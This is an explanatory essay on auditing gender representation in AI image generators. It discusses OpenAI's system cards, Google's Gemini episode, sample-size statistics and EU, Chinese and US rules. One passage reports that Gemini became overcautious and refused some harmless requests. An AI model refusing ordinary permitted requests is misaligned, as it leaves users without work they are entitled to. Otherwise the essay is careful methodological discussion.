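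OpenAI tested ChatGPT's prompt rewriting by measuring whether it added race and gender where they were missing, and in what proportions. This test avoids the errors of gender classifiers because the gender is written in the prompt. For pictures of one person, it is also a reasonable substitute for counting the images by gender, since image models usually follow a gender given in the prompt.

The substitute is less reliable for pictures of several people, because a description of one person can affect another. In the card's example of a female violinist and a male guitarist, describing the guitarist as Asian tended to make the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt did not mention her race. Rewriting also caused new mistakes. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things.

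The company tried several set-ups, some of which had another language model revise the prompt a second time:

| Instructions for ChatGPT | No second revision | Revision by GPT-4 | Revision by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Adjusted | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and they are useful only for comparing the set-ups. OpenAI released the set-up that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. It scored 3.2 points higher than the original, about a fifth of the 16.3-point gain that the best set-up achieved. The card sets no minimum score for release, so OpenAI was not obliged to use the best-scoring set-up.

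The tests covered one difference in how women and men appear. The early version sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, from harmless prompts such as one about a person enjoying a picnic in the park. OpenAI added a step that reruns the prompt when a classifier flags the picture, using the classifier to steer noise removal away from suggestive content. The released version produced suggestive pictures 0.7% of the time on prompts chosen to provoke them. The card doesn't give separate rates for women and men, so the problem may still have affected women more.

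### Google's suspension of Gemini's pictures of people

Attempts to make pictures more diverse can also go too far. In February 2024, about three weeks after Google added picture generation to its Gemini app, users shared pictures the app had made of a female pope and of Black men as founding fathers of the United States. Google then suspended the app's ability to generate pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people, but the tuning failed to account for prompts that should clearly not produce a range. He added that the system had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

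An audit that checks only for too few women would miss the first of these failures. Suppose it flags any prompt for which women make up less than 30% of the pictures. Before the tuning, a model produces 10% women for "an engineer" and none for "a medieval pope", so the audit flags both, although the second result is correct. After the tuning, both prompts produce 50% women and pass, so the new error in the pope pictures looks like an improvement. To catch it, the audit would need a separate expected share of women for each prompt and would have to flag deviations in either direction.

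Raghavan's post describes the tuning but not the tests before launch, so it doesn't show that Google looked for errors in only one direction. A check with a few historical prompts would probably have revealed the problem.

### The gender figures in the 2025 system card

In March 2025 OpenAI released 4o image generation, a new image generator inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the new generator's results with DALL-E 3's. The new generator is autoregressive, so its results are not evidence about diffusion models.

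The test used prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. The company repeated each prompt 20 times. It reports the overall gender split and two measures of variety:

| Prompts | System | Men | Women | Prompts that produced both genders | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | DALL-E 3 | 86% | 14% | 35% | 0.17 |
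| Individuals | 4o image generation | 79% | 21% | 46% | 0.27 |
| Groups | DALL-E 3 | 61% | 35% | 95% | 0.82 |
| Groups | 4o image generation | 56% | 44% | 100% | 0.95 |

OpenAI concludes that the new system is less biased than DALL-E 3 on every measure but still favours men. The figures support this if bias is measured against an even split between men and women. The card does not report error rates for the gender labels, but labelling errors are unlikely to change the conclusion. If 5% of women and 5% of men were mislabelled, the true shares of women among individuals would be 10% and about 18%, a gap slightly larger than the reported 7 points.

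DALL-E 3's figures for groups add up to only 96%, although the company had adjusted all its figures to total 100%. The share of women in groups could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 39%, which is more than twice the share for individuals. This fits the company's stated policy of making groups more diverse when the prompt leaves their composition open. The effect of that policy would not show up in an outside audit that keeps only pictures of one person.

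The figure of 86% men is hard to reconcile with the 2023 card, in which OpenAI described the people in DALL-E 3's default pictures as disproportionately female. The prompts may explain the difference, since the earlier statement relied partly on pictures that users requested during the trial and the later figure came from a fixed set of test prompts. If many early users asked for portraits of women, their pictures would lean female even if the model usually drew doctors as men. OpenAI had also changed the instructions for rewriting prompts in the meantime. It does not discuss the contradiction in either card, although conflicting results could lead a developer to correct the system in the wrong direction.

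### What the two measures of variety miss

The percentage of prompts that produced both genders is easy to understand, but it can be high even when nearly all the pictures show the same gender. A prompt with one woman in 20 pictures counts as much as a prompt with ten. If a model showed women 5% of the time for every prompt, about 64% of prompts would produce at least one woman in 20 pictures. At 15%, about 96% would. 4o image generation scored 46%, although its share of women was 21%.

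The score also depends on the number of pictures, since a larger batch is more likely to include an exception. If a prompt produces 20 men and no women, the true share of women could still be as high as 14%.

Entropy measures how evenly the pictures are divided. If p is the share of women, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when everyone has the same gender and 1 when the split is even. The overall share of 21% women would give an entropy of about 0.74, but OpenAI's figure was 0.27, so the company presumably calculated it for each prompt and averaged the results. An entropy of 0.27 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5, so a typical prompt was much more one-sided than the overall split of 79% men to 21% women. Some prompts must have produced mostly women, which made the overall split more balanced.

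Entropy does not show which gender is in the majority. A prompt that gives 90% men and one that gives 90% women have the same entropy, so a system could reverse every majority without changing its score. The overall shares of men and women would reveal a general reversal, but not a mix of changes in which some occupations moved towards women and others towards men. The card doesn't list the share of women for each prompt, which would show both kinds of change.

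None of these figures measures bias amplification, because the card gives no training-data baseline for comparison. The card also sets no limit on acceptable imbalance. OpenAI states that the figures do not imply a single correct balance, but it treats higher entropy as better and planned to use entropy to track progress. It also intended to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training.

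Raising entropy for every prompt would repeat Google's mistake, and the card includes a separate test for that. It uses prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which the company expects no variety, and measures how often the people shown have the expected characteristics. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation 97%. The card doesn't report gender separately, so the remaining errors could concern gender, race or both. A developer who runs both kinds of test can still see whether added variety has spread to prompts where it doesn't belong.

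### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) includes no measure of gender representation. Its main test used prompts designed to produce pictures that break OpenAI's content rules. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 pictures broke the rules, and the safeguards caught all but 27 of those. OpenAI also had a bioweapons expert check whether the system's infographics could help a novice make dangerous substances.

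OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) has no such measure either. It reports results for nine categories of harmful content, including sexual, hateful and political pictures. For the two versions of the new model, 1.09% and 1.41% of test prompts led to a forbidden picture that the safeguards failed to block, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0.

These tests judge each picture separately, so they can't detect a gender imbalance across pictures, however large. A thousand pictures of male engineers would all pass, because none of them breaks a rule. The sexual content category could catch some sexualised pictures of women, but the card does not report results by the gender of the person shown.

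In other respects, the September card's reporting is better than that of the 2025 gender figures. OpenAI gives separate results for each category, tests whether the differences from the previous model could be due to chance, and warns that its automatic labels may contain errors. The same approach would work for the share of women in each group of occupations.

The company may have repeated the 2025 evaluation and left the results out of the 2026 cards, since both cards concentrate on risks that had grown since the previous release, such as convincing deepfakes. But without published figures, readers cannot tell whether the share of men has changed from 79%, or whether the more diverse training examples that the company planned in 2025 had any effect. Outside audits can measure the released product but can't show what the company knew before release.

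The company released its next version, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026. The summary of its model card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, but it is unclear from the summary whether the evaluations include gender. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools. If one in a thousand came from a gender-neutral prompt for a single worker, a 7-point change in the share of women, as between DALL-E 3 and 4o image generation, would change the perceived gender in 280,000 of those 4 million pictures each week.

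## Designing a deviation audit for a project

A team that builds on another company's image model can run a useful deviation audit without seeing the training data. Before it looks at any results, it has to choose a reference and decide who may stop the release. It also has to set its own tolerance in advance, because the EU, Chinese and US rules and guidance covered below set no numerical limit on gender shares. The audit needs more pictures per occupation than most published audits used.

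Suppose a company is about to release version 2 of an illustration tool for schools. A teacher types a description, a language model rewrites it, and an image model bought from a supplier makes the picture. Version 2 uses a newer image model than version 1. The company wants to audit how the tool shows 62 occupations.

### Choosing a reference and a tolerance

The reference should depend on the pictures' purpose. Pupils will see these pictures of people at work, and the company doesn't want to discourage girls or boys from any job, so it chooses an even split between women and men. The company can't calculate a training baseline without the supplier's data, and that baseline would be the wrong test here anyway, because a model that reproduced a training share of 10% women among engineers would pass.

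The company uses version 1 as an additional reference because a sudden change can reveal a fault in the new version. It also sets separate expected shares for historical prompts such as "a medieval pope", to avoid the kind of error that led Google to suspend Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

To choose a tolerance, the company can start from what a user would see. Suppose a teacher generates five pictures of engineers. If women make up 50% of the model's pictures of engineers, the chance that all five show men is about 3%. That chance rises to 8% if the share of women is 40%, 33% if it is 20%, and 59% if it is 10%. The company decides it can accept 8% but not 33%, and sets a tolerance of 10 points, so women must appear in between 40% and 60% of the pictures for each job.

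Jin and colleagues used the same range to audit nine generators, with 246 prompts in all and 100 pictures per prompt. None of the generators met it for gender. DALL-E 3 came closest, with a score equivalent to a gap of 18 points from an even split. Jin and colleagues derived the range from the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to screen hiring decisions for discrimination, but their range is looser. The four-fifths rule requires the smaller group's rate to be at least 80% of the larger group's. Applied to the numbers of women and men in pictures, that would allow a split no wider than about 44 to 56, while a split of 40 to 60 gives a ratio of only 67%.

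A tolerance also has to suit the number of pictures. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested whether details such as gender, clothing and tools stay the same when a prompt puts a worker in a different setting. They counted a detail as stable only if a statistical test found no significant change and its frequency varied by less than 5 percentage points across three kinds of prompt. Requiring both is sensible because a test on a small sample can miss a real change. But they had an average of only 60 pictures for each combination of job, model and kind of prompt. If the true share were 50% for all three kinds, the measured shares would usually differ by more than 5 points by chance. The rule works better for details that appear in nearly every picture, because their measured shares vary less by chance.

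### Writing prompts as users write them

A list of bare job titles is easy to test but leaves out much of what users type. If its privacy terms allow, the company can use requests that teachers sent to version 1, removing those that state or imply a gender. It should keep the mix of short requests, long descriptions and scenes with several people.

Adding a few words to a prompt can greatly change the gender balance of the images. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, report that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated only men when prompted for an engineer concentrating on a design problem with a serious expression, but 85% women when prompted for a doctor with compassionate eyes and a warm smile.

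An automated search found prompts that skew the image model's output toward men or women. A language model writes each prompt word by word, under instructions not to mention gender. At each step, classifiers that read the image model's internal activity estimate which continuations would produce more men, or more women, and the search keeps the most promising ones.

The search also exposed imbalances in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. Men appeared in 49% of the retrained model's pictures with prompts written by people, but in 76% with prompts from the search. Because the search looks for the worst cases, the 76% figure is not an estimate of what users would typically get. It does show that a balanced result on a fixed list of prompts may not extend to other prompts.

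The company can't run this search on a bought model, because the search needs access to the model's internal activity. But prompts from a simpler method without the classifiers, labelled "LLM (biased)" in the paper, produced 73% men in the retrained model, so outsiders can probably find many of these prompts too. *MineTheGap* (2025) also searches for prompts automatically. In its user study of 1,200 judgements, people consistently rated pictures from the mined prompts as more biased than pictures from random ones. The company should report results from such prompts separately, because including them would make the main average meaningless.

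The audit should include some prompts that show workers away from work, such as a doctor exercising in a park, because stereotypes can persist when the setting changes. Kolli and colleagues used four models to generate 66,240 pictures of 92 occupations, from prompts with no setting, a fitting setting or an unrelated one. Demographic cues, typical clothing and tools remained common even in unrelated settings, while composition and camera framing changed more.

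The company also adds prompts that do name a gender, to check that the tool follows them. In tests by Jin and colleagues, 0.2% to 6.8% of pictures showed the wrong gender, depending on the model.

### Testing the whole product

The audit should send prompts through the same route as a teacher's request, including the rewriting step and any filters, because testing only the supplier's image model could give very different results.

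In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied eight image generators, four of which use a language model to interpret the prompt. Those four produced more demographically skewed images, and the skew grew as prompts became more detailed. The comparison is only suggestive for gender, because the score combines gender with age, ethnicity and appearance, and the generators also differ in other ways.

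In one test, removing the built-in instructions that tell the language model how to interpret a request weakened the gender associations in its output. The demographic traits in the model's reading of a neutral prompt also matched those in the finished picture 64% of the time. The company should therefore save each rewritten prompt and run a smaller test with rewriting turned off. If the share of women is 45% without rewriting and 30% with it, the rewriting step is the part to repair.

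Any extra training should come before the audit. Jin and colleagues found that RealisticVision 6.0, which another developer adapted from Stable Diffusion, had a gender score equivalent to being about 44 points from an even split, compared with 29 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The audit must use the same settings that users will get, because guidance and the number of sampling steps can change the share of women in the images. The company records the model version, these settings, the image size and the date. It generates each image from a different random seed and saves the seeds so that it can repeat the test later, if the supplier's system allows this.

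### How many pictures to make

If every picture is a separate draw, the 95% margin of error for a share p measured from n pictures is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Usable pictures | Margin at 50% women | Margin at 10% women |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±2.6 points |
| 1,250 | ±2.8 points | ±1.7 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.8 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. The formula is unreliable when the share is close to 0% or 100%. If none of 100 pictures shows a woman, it gives a margin of zero, although the true share could be above zero. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Roos and colleagues used for their intervals, gives an upper limit of 3.6% in this case.

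These numbers refer to usable pictures, and some prompts produce many unusable ones. Girrbach and colleagues dropped any prompt that had fewer than 100 usable pictures out of 200. For FLUX, their filters kept 97% of the occupation pictures but only 67% of the everyday activity pictures.

Comparing two versions takes more pictures than measuring one, because both measurements contain chance errors. Suppose the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% women to 25%, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The number of pictures it needs from each version is

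(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

Here, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With 500 pictures from each version, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 43%, and with 100 it would be about 12%. A finding of "no significant change" from 100 pictures per version is therefore very weak evidence against a change of this size.

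A large number of pictures from one prompt is not enough either. It gives a precise result for that prompt, but teachers will word their requests differently. Suppose the share of women for a job varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points. The same 500 pictures then give very different margins for users' requests in general:

| Design | Approximate margin |
|---|---|
| 5 wordings, 100 pictures each | ±14 points |
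| 50 wordings, 10 pictures each | ±6 points |
| 50 wordings, 25 pictures each (1,250 in total) | ±5 points |

The company chooses 50 wordings for each job and 25 usable pictures for each wording, which makes 77,500 pictures per version for the 62 jobs. It uses the same wordings for both versions so that differences between wordings don't affect the comparison.

### False alarms

If nothing has changed between the versions, a test at the 5% level will still flag each job 5% of the time. Across 62 jobs, that is about three false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is about 96%. A team that sees false alarms in nearly every audit may start to ignore alarms altogether.

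The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each job is then flagged only if chance would produce a difference that large less than 0.08% of the time (5% / 62), which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 62 jobs below 5%. But it also makes real changes harder to detect. To keep an 80% chance of finding the fall from 30% to 25%, the company would need about 2,800 pictures per job from each version instead of 1,250.

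An audit needs fewer pictures if it uses the ordinary 5% test as a first screen and then tests the flagged jobs again with new pictures from both versions. If nothing has changed, about three jobs will need a second test, and only about one audit in six or seven will falsely flag a job both times. But a real fall from 30% to 25% has to be detected twice, which lowers the chance of finding it from 80% to 64%.

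A confirmed change may still be too small to matter, so the company compares it with a tolerance of 5 points. If the true fall is exactly 5 points, the measured fall is about as likely to be above the limit as below it, whatever the sample size.

### Labelling and comparing the pictures

The company uses a gender classifier and has people label a random sample of the pictures from each version to correct the classifier's errors. It also reports how many pictures it discarded.

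*Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) proposes another way to allow for these errors, developed for collections of face pictures. If 3% of the people labelled as men are actually women and 5% of those labelled as women are actually men, the method randomly switches those percentages of the labels and repeats the statistical test. It does this many times and uses the median result, so a difference counts only if it still appears under typical labelling errors. As with other corrections, the error rates must come from the audit's own pictures.

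The company then applies a rule with three possible results. A job passes if its whole likely range lies between 40% and 60%, and fails if the whole range lies outside those limits. Otherwise the result is undecided. Here are four invented results:

| Job | Women, version 1 | Women, version 2 | Likely range, version 2 | Compared with 40–60% | Compared with version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 31% | 33% | 28–38% | Fails | Passes |
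| Nurse | 64% | 61% | 56–66% | Undecided | Passes |
| Pilot | 55% | 48% | 43–53% | Passes | Flagged, down 7 points |
| Teacher | 52% | 52% | 47–57% | Passes | Passes |

The results for engineers show why the previous version is a poor reference on its own. Version 2 passes that comparison because it is slightly better than version 1, but it has inherited most of the original imbalance. The result for pilots is the opposite. Their share is acceptable, but the company should find out why it fell, because the cause may affect other prompts. For nurses, testing more wordings would narrow the range more than generating more pictures from the same wordings.

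### Small changes that add up

Comparing each version only with the last one can also miss a slow decline. Suppose women are 55% of the pilots in the first release and lose 4 points in each of the next five:

| Release | Women | Change from previous release (tolerance 5 points) | Change from first release (tolerance 5 points) | Compared with 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | – | – | Passes |
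| 2 | 51% | −4, passes | −4, passes | Passes |
| 3 | 47% | −4, passes | −8, flagged | Passes |
| 4 | 43% | −4, passes | −12, flagged | Passes |
| 5 | 39% | −4, passes | −16, flagged | Fails |
| 6 | 35% | −4, passes | −20, flagged | Fails |

Every update passes the comparison with the previous release, although the share has fallen by 20 points in total. A comparison with the first release catches the decline at the third release, and the fixed range catches it at the fifth. (The table ignores chance errors, which would leave some of these results undecided.)

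The company therefore keeps the pictures, prompts and settings from version 1. The supplier may later withdraw the old model, and the company could then no longer regenerate the pictures. Whenever the company changes its classifier, it should relabel the old pictures with the new one, or a difference between the two classifiers could look like a change in the model.

### Who may stop the release

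An audit has little effect if nobody has to act on it. The illustration company should therefore name one person who can delay the release, preferably someone whose targets don't depend on the launch date. That person should approve the reference, the tolerance and the rule for undecided results before anyone sees the pictures.

If a job fails, the company can change the rewriting instructions, block the affected prompts for now, or release the tool with a written explanation of the exception. After a repair, it should test wordings it did not use while making the repair, because the fix may work only for the prompts on its list.

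Repeating the audit until it passes would defeat its purpose. A faulty version with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The company should therefore report every attempt and combine the results when the product has not changed.

### How strict an audit needs to be

Two papers from 2026 approach this question differently. Smith and colleagues argue that whether an audit needs a tolerance depends on what someone intends to claim. A study that explores how a model behaves can report the gaps without one, but anyone who says a model is fair enough to approve or release should set the tolerance beforehand. On this view, the illustration company needs a pass-or-fail rule even though its product carries little legal risk.

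Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, make the depth of the audit depend on how people will use the pictures. They describe three cases based on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act:

| Use | Risk level in the paper | Recommended audit |
|---|---|---|
| Police sketches of suspects | High | Gender counts, tests for hidden associations, and effects on later tasks, repeated with different wordings and starting noise |
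| Public health and media pictures | Limited | Gender counts first, then tests for stereotypes, sexualised pictures and failure to follow a stated gender |
| Classroom and creative pictures | Minimal | A light check of gender counts on relevant prompts, with more tests if a particular harm seems likely |

Luna and colleagues also provide a template for recording an audit, with entries for the context, how bias might appear, an example, the possible harms and the planned tests. The harms include stereotyped or degrading pictures and worse results for one gender, so the template prompts a team to look beyond the numbers of women and men. But it has no separate entry for a tolerance or for the person who decides. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the whole framework in practice.

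A team can use the template to decide what to test and the rule from Smith and colleagues to turn the result into a decision. The risk levels are a weaker guide to how much testing a product needs. A classroom tool counts as minimal risk, yet it could shape how millions of children picture a scientist. Luna and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending stricter checks if a product moves into wider public use.

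Neither paper settles which reference to use or how large the tolerance should be. Smith and colleagues don't recommend either an even split or workforce figures for all uses, and their survey classifies the 2023 study by Naik and Nushi inconsistently. One section lists it as measuring distance from a target without a pass-or-fail rule, and another lists it as having such a rule. Reporting how many jobs fall within 5% of workforce figures evidently doesn't imply that the others fail.

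Luna and colleagues catalogue 38 ways of measuring gender bias in generated pictures, from papers published between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 28 rely on labelling people's gender. Four are described as comparisons with real-world shares. None is described as a comparison with training data, so a team choosing its method from this catalogue would be unlikely to measure bias amplification in the strict sense.

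### Laws and standards

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release. Providers must check their training and testing data for possible biases, and must test the system against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance. The Act lets providers choose the thresholds and sets no limit for gender shares.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as the Spanish law firm Garrigues explains. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

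Most image generators will probably remain outside the high-risk group even then. For education, the Act lists uses such as deciding on admissions, marking students' work and monitoring exams, so a tool that illustrates worksheets does not become high-risk just because schools use it. Luna and colleagues give police sketches as a high-risk example, but this is less clear than they suggest, because the Act lists particular police uses and does not name sketches.

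Suppliers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document their training data, including any methods for detecting identifiable biases, but customers have no right to know the share of each gender in that data.

The amendment also makes some audits legally easier by extending the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. This helps more with a training baseline, which uses photographs of real people, than with pictures of invented people. The European Commission also plans to issue guidelines on risk and quality management for high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) from the privacy think tank FPF.

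China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover image generators offered to the public. They require providers to take effective measures against discrimination, including by gender, when they choose training data, train models and run the service.

TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, requires providers to check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions must cover gender discrimination, among other risks. But providers judge each output separately, so the rule does not limit gender imbalance across a set of images.

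In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias, record the results and decide whether a system should go ahead. NIST explicitly leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Luna and colleagues also review international standards from ISO and IEEE, and conclude that regulators and standards bodies recommend audits but give only general guidance on how to carry them out.

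The illustration company could therefore release its tool in the EU or the US without measuring gender shares, unless a contract or another law requires the measurement. In China it would have to take steps against discrimination, but it could choose how to measure imbalance.

### What an audit can catch

Some deviations appear only after release, so the company should repeat a smaller audit regularly and whenever the supplier announces an update. It could also monitor the pictures that users request. *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that counts the pictures generated since each gender last appeared. If the count nears a set limit, the program adds an instruction to the next prompt.

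With a limit of five, every five relevant pictures must include at least one woman and one man. This prevents extreme imbalance but still allows a 20 to 80 split. A tighter limit would interfere more often with models that have no imbalance. Even with a limit of five, a model with a perfectly even split has about a 3% chance, after each picture of a woman, of breaking the rule by producing five pictures of men in a row. The program also has to track each kind of request separately, because a model's balance can differ between them. In one set of examples, DALL-E 3 varied gender well for successful business leaders but less well for poor people.

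The table shows what the company can expect from its audit:

| Deviation | Can the audit catch it before release? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A large gap from an even split for a tested job | Yes | Enough pictures and varied wordings |
| A sudden large change from the last version | Yes | The same prompts for both versions |
| An imbalance inherited from earlier versions | Only with added checks | A reference other than the last version |
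| A slow decline over several releases | Only with added checks | Saved pictures from the first release |
| Amplification of the training data's imbalance | Only with added checks | Access to the training data, or figures from the supplier |
| An imbalance that appears only with certain descriptions | Only with added checks | Detailed prompts and a search for difficult cases |
| Too much variety in historical pictures | Only with added checks | An expected share for each prompt |
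| Women posing while men work | Only with added checks | Labels for activity, pose and objects |
| Failure to follow a stated gender | Only with added checks | Prompts that name a gender |
| An imbalance in a language the team did not test | No | Tests in that language before offering it |
| An imbalance in a use nobody expected | No | Monitoring of requests and user complaints |
| A change from a later update by the supplier | No | A repeat audit after each update |
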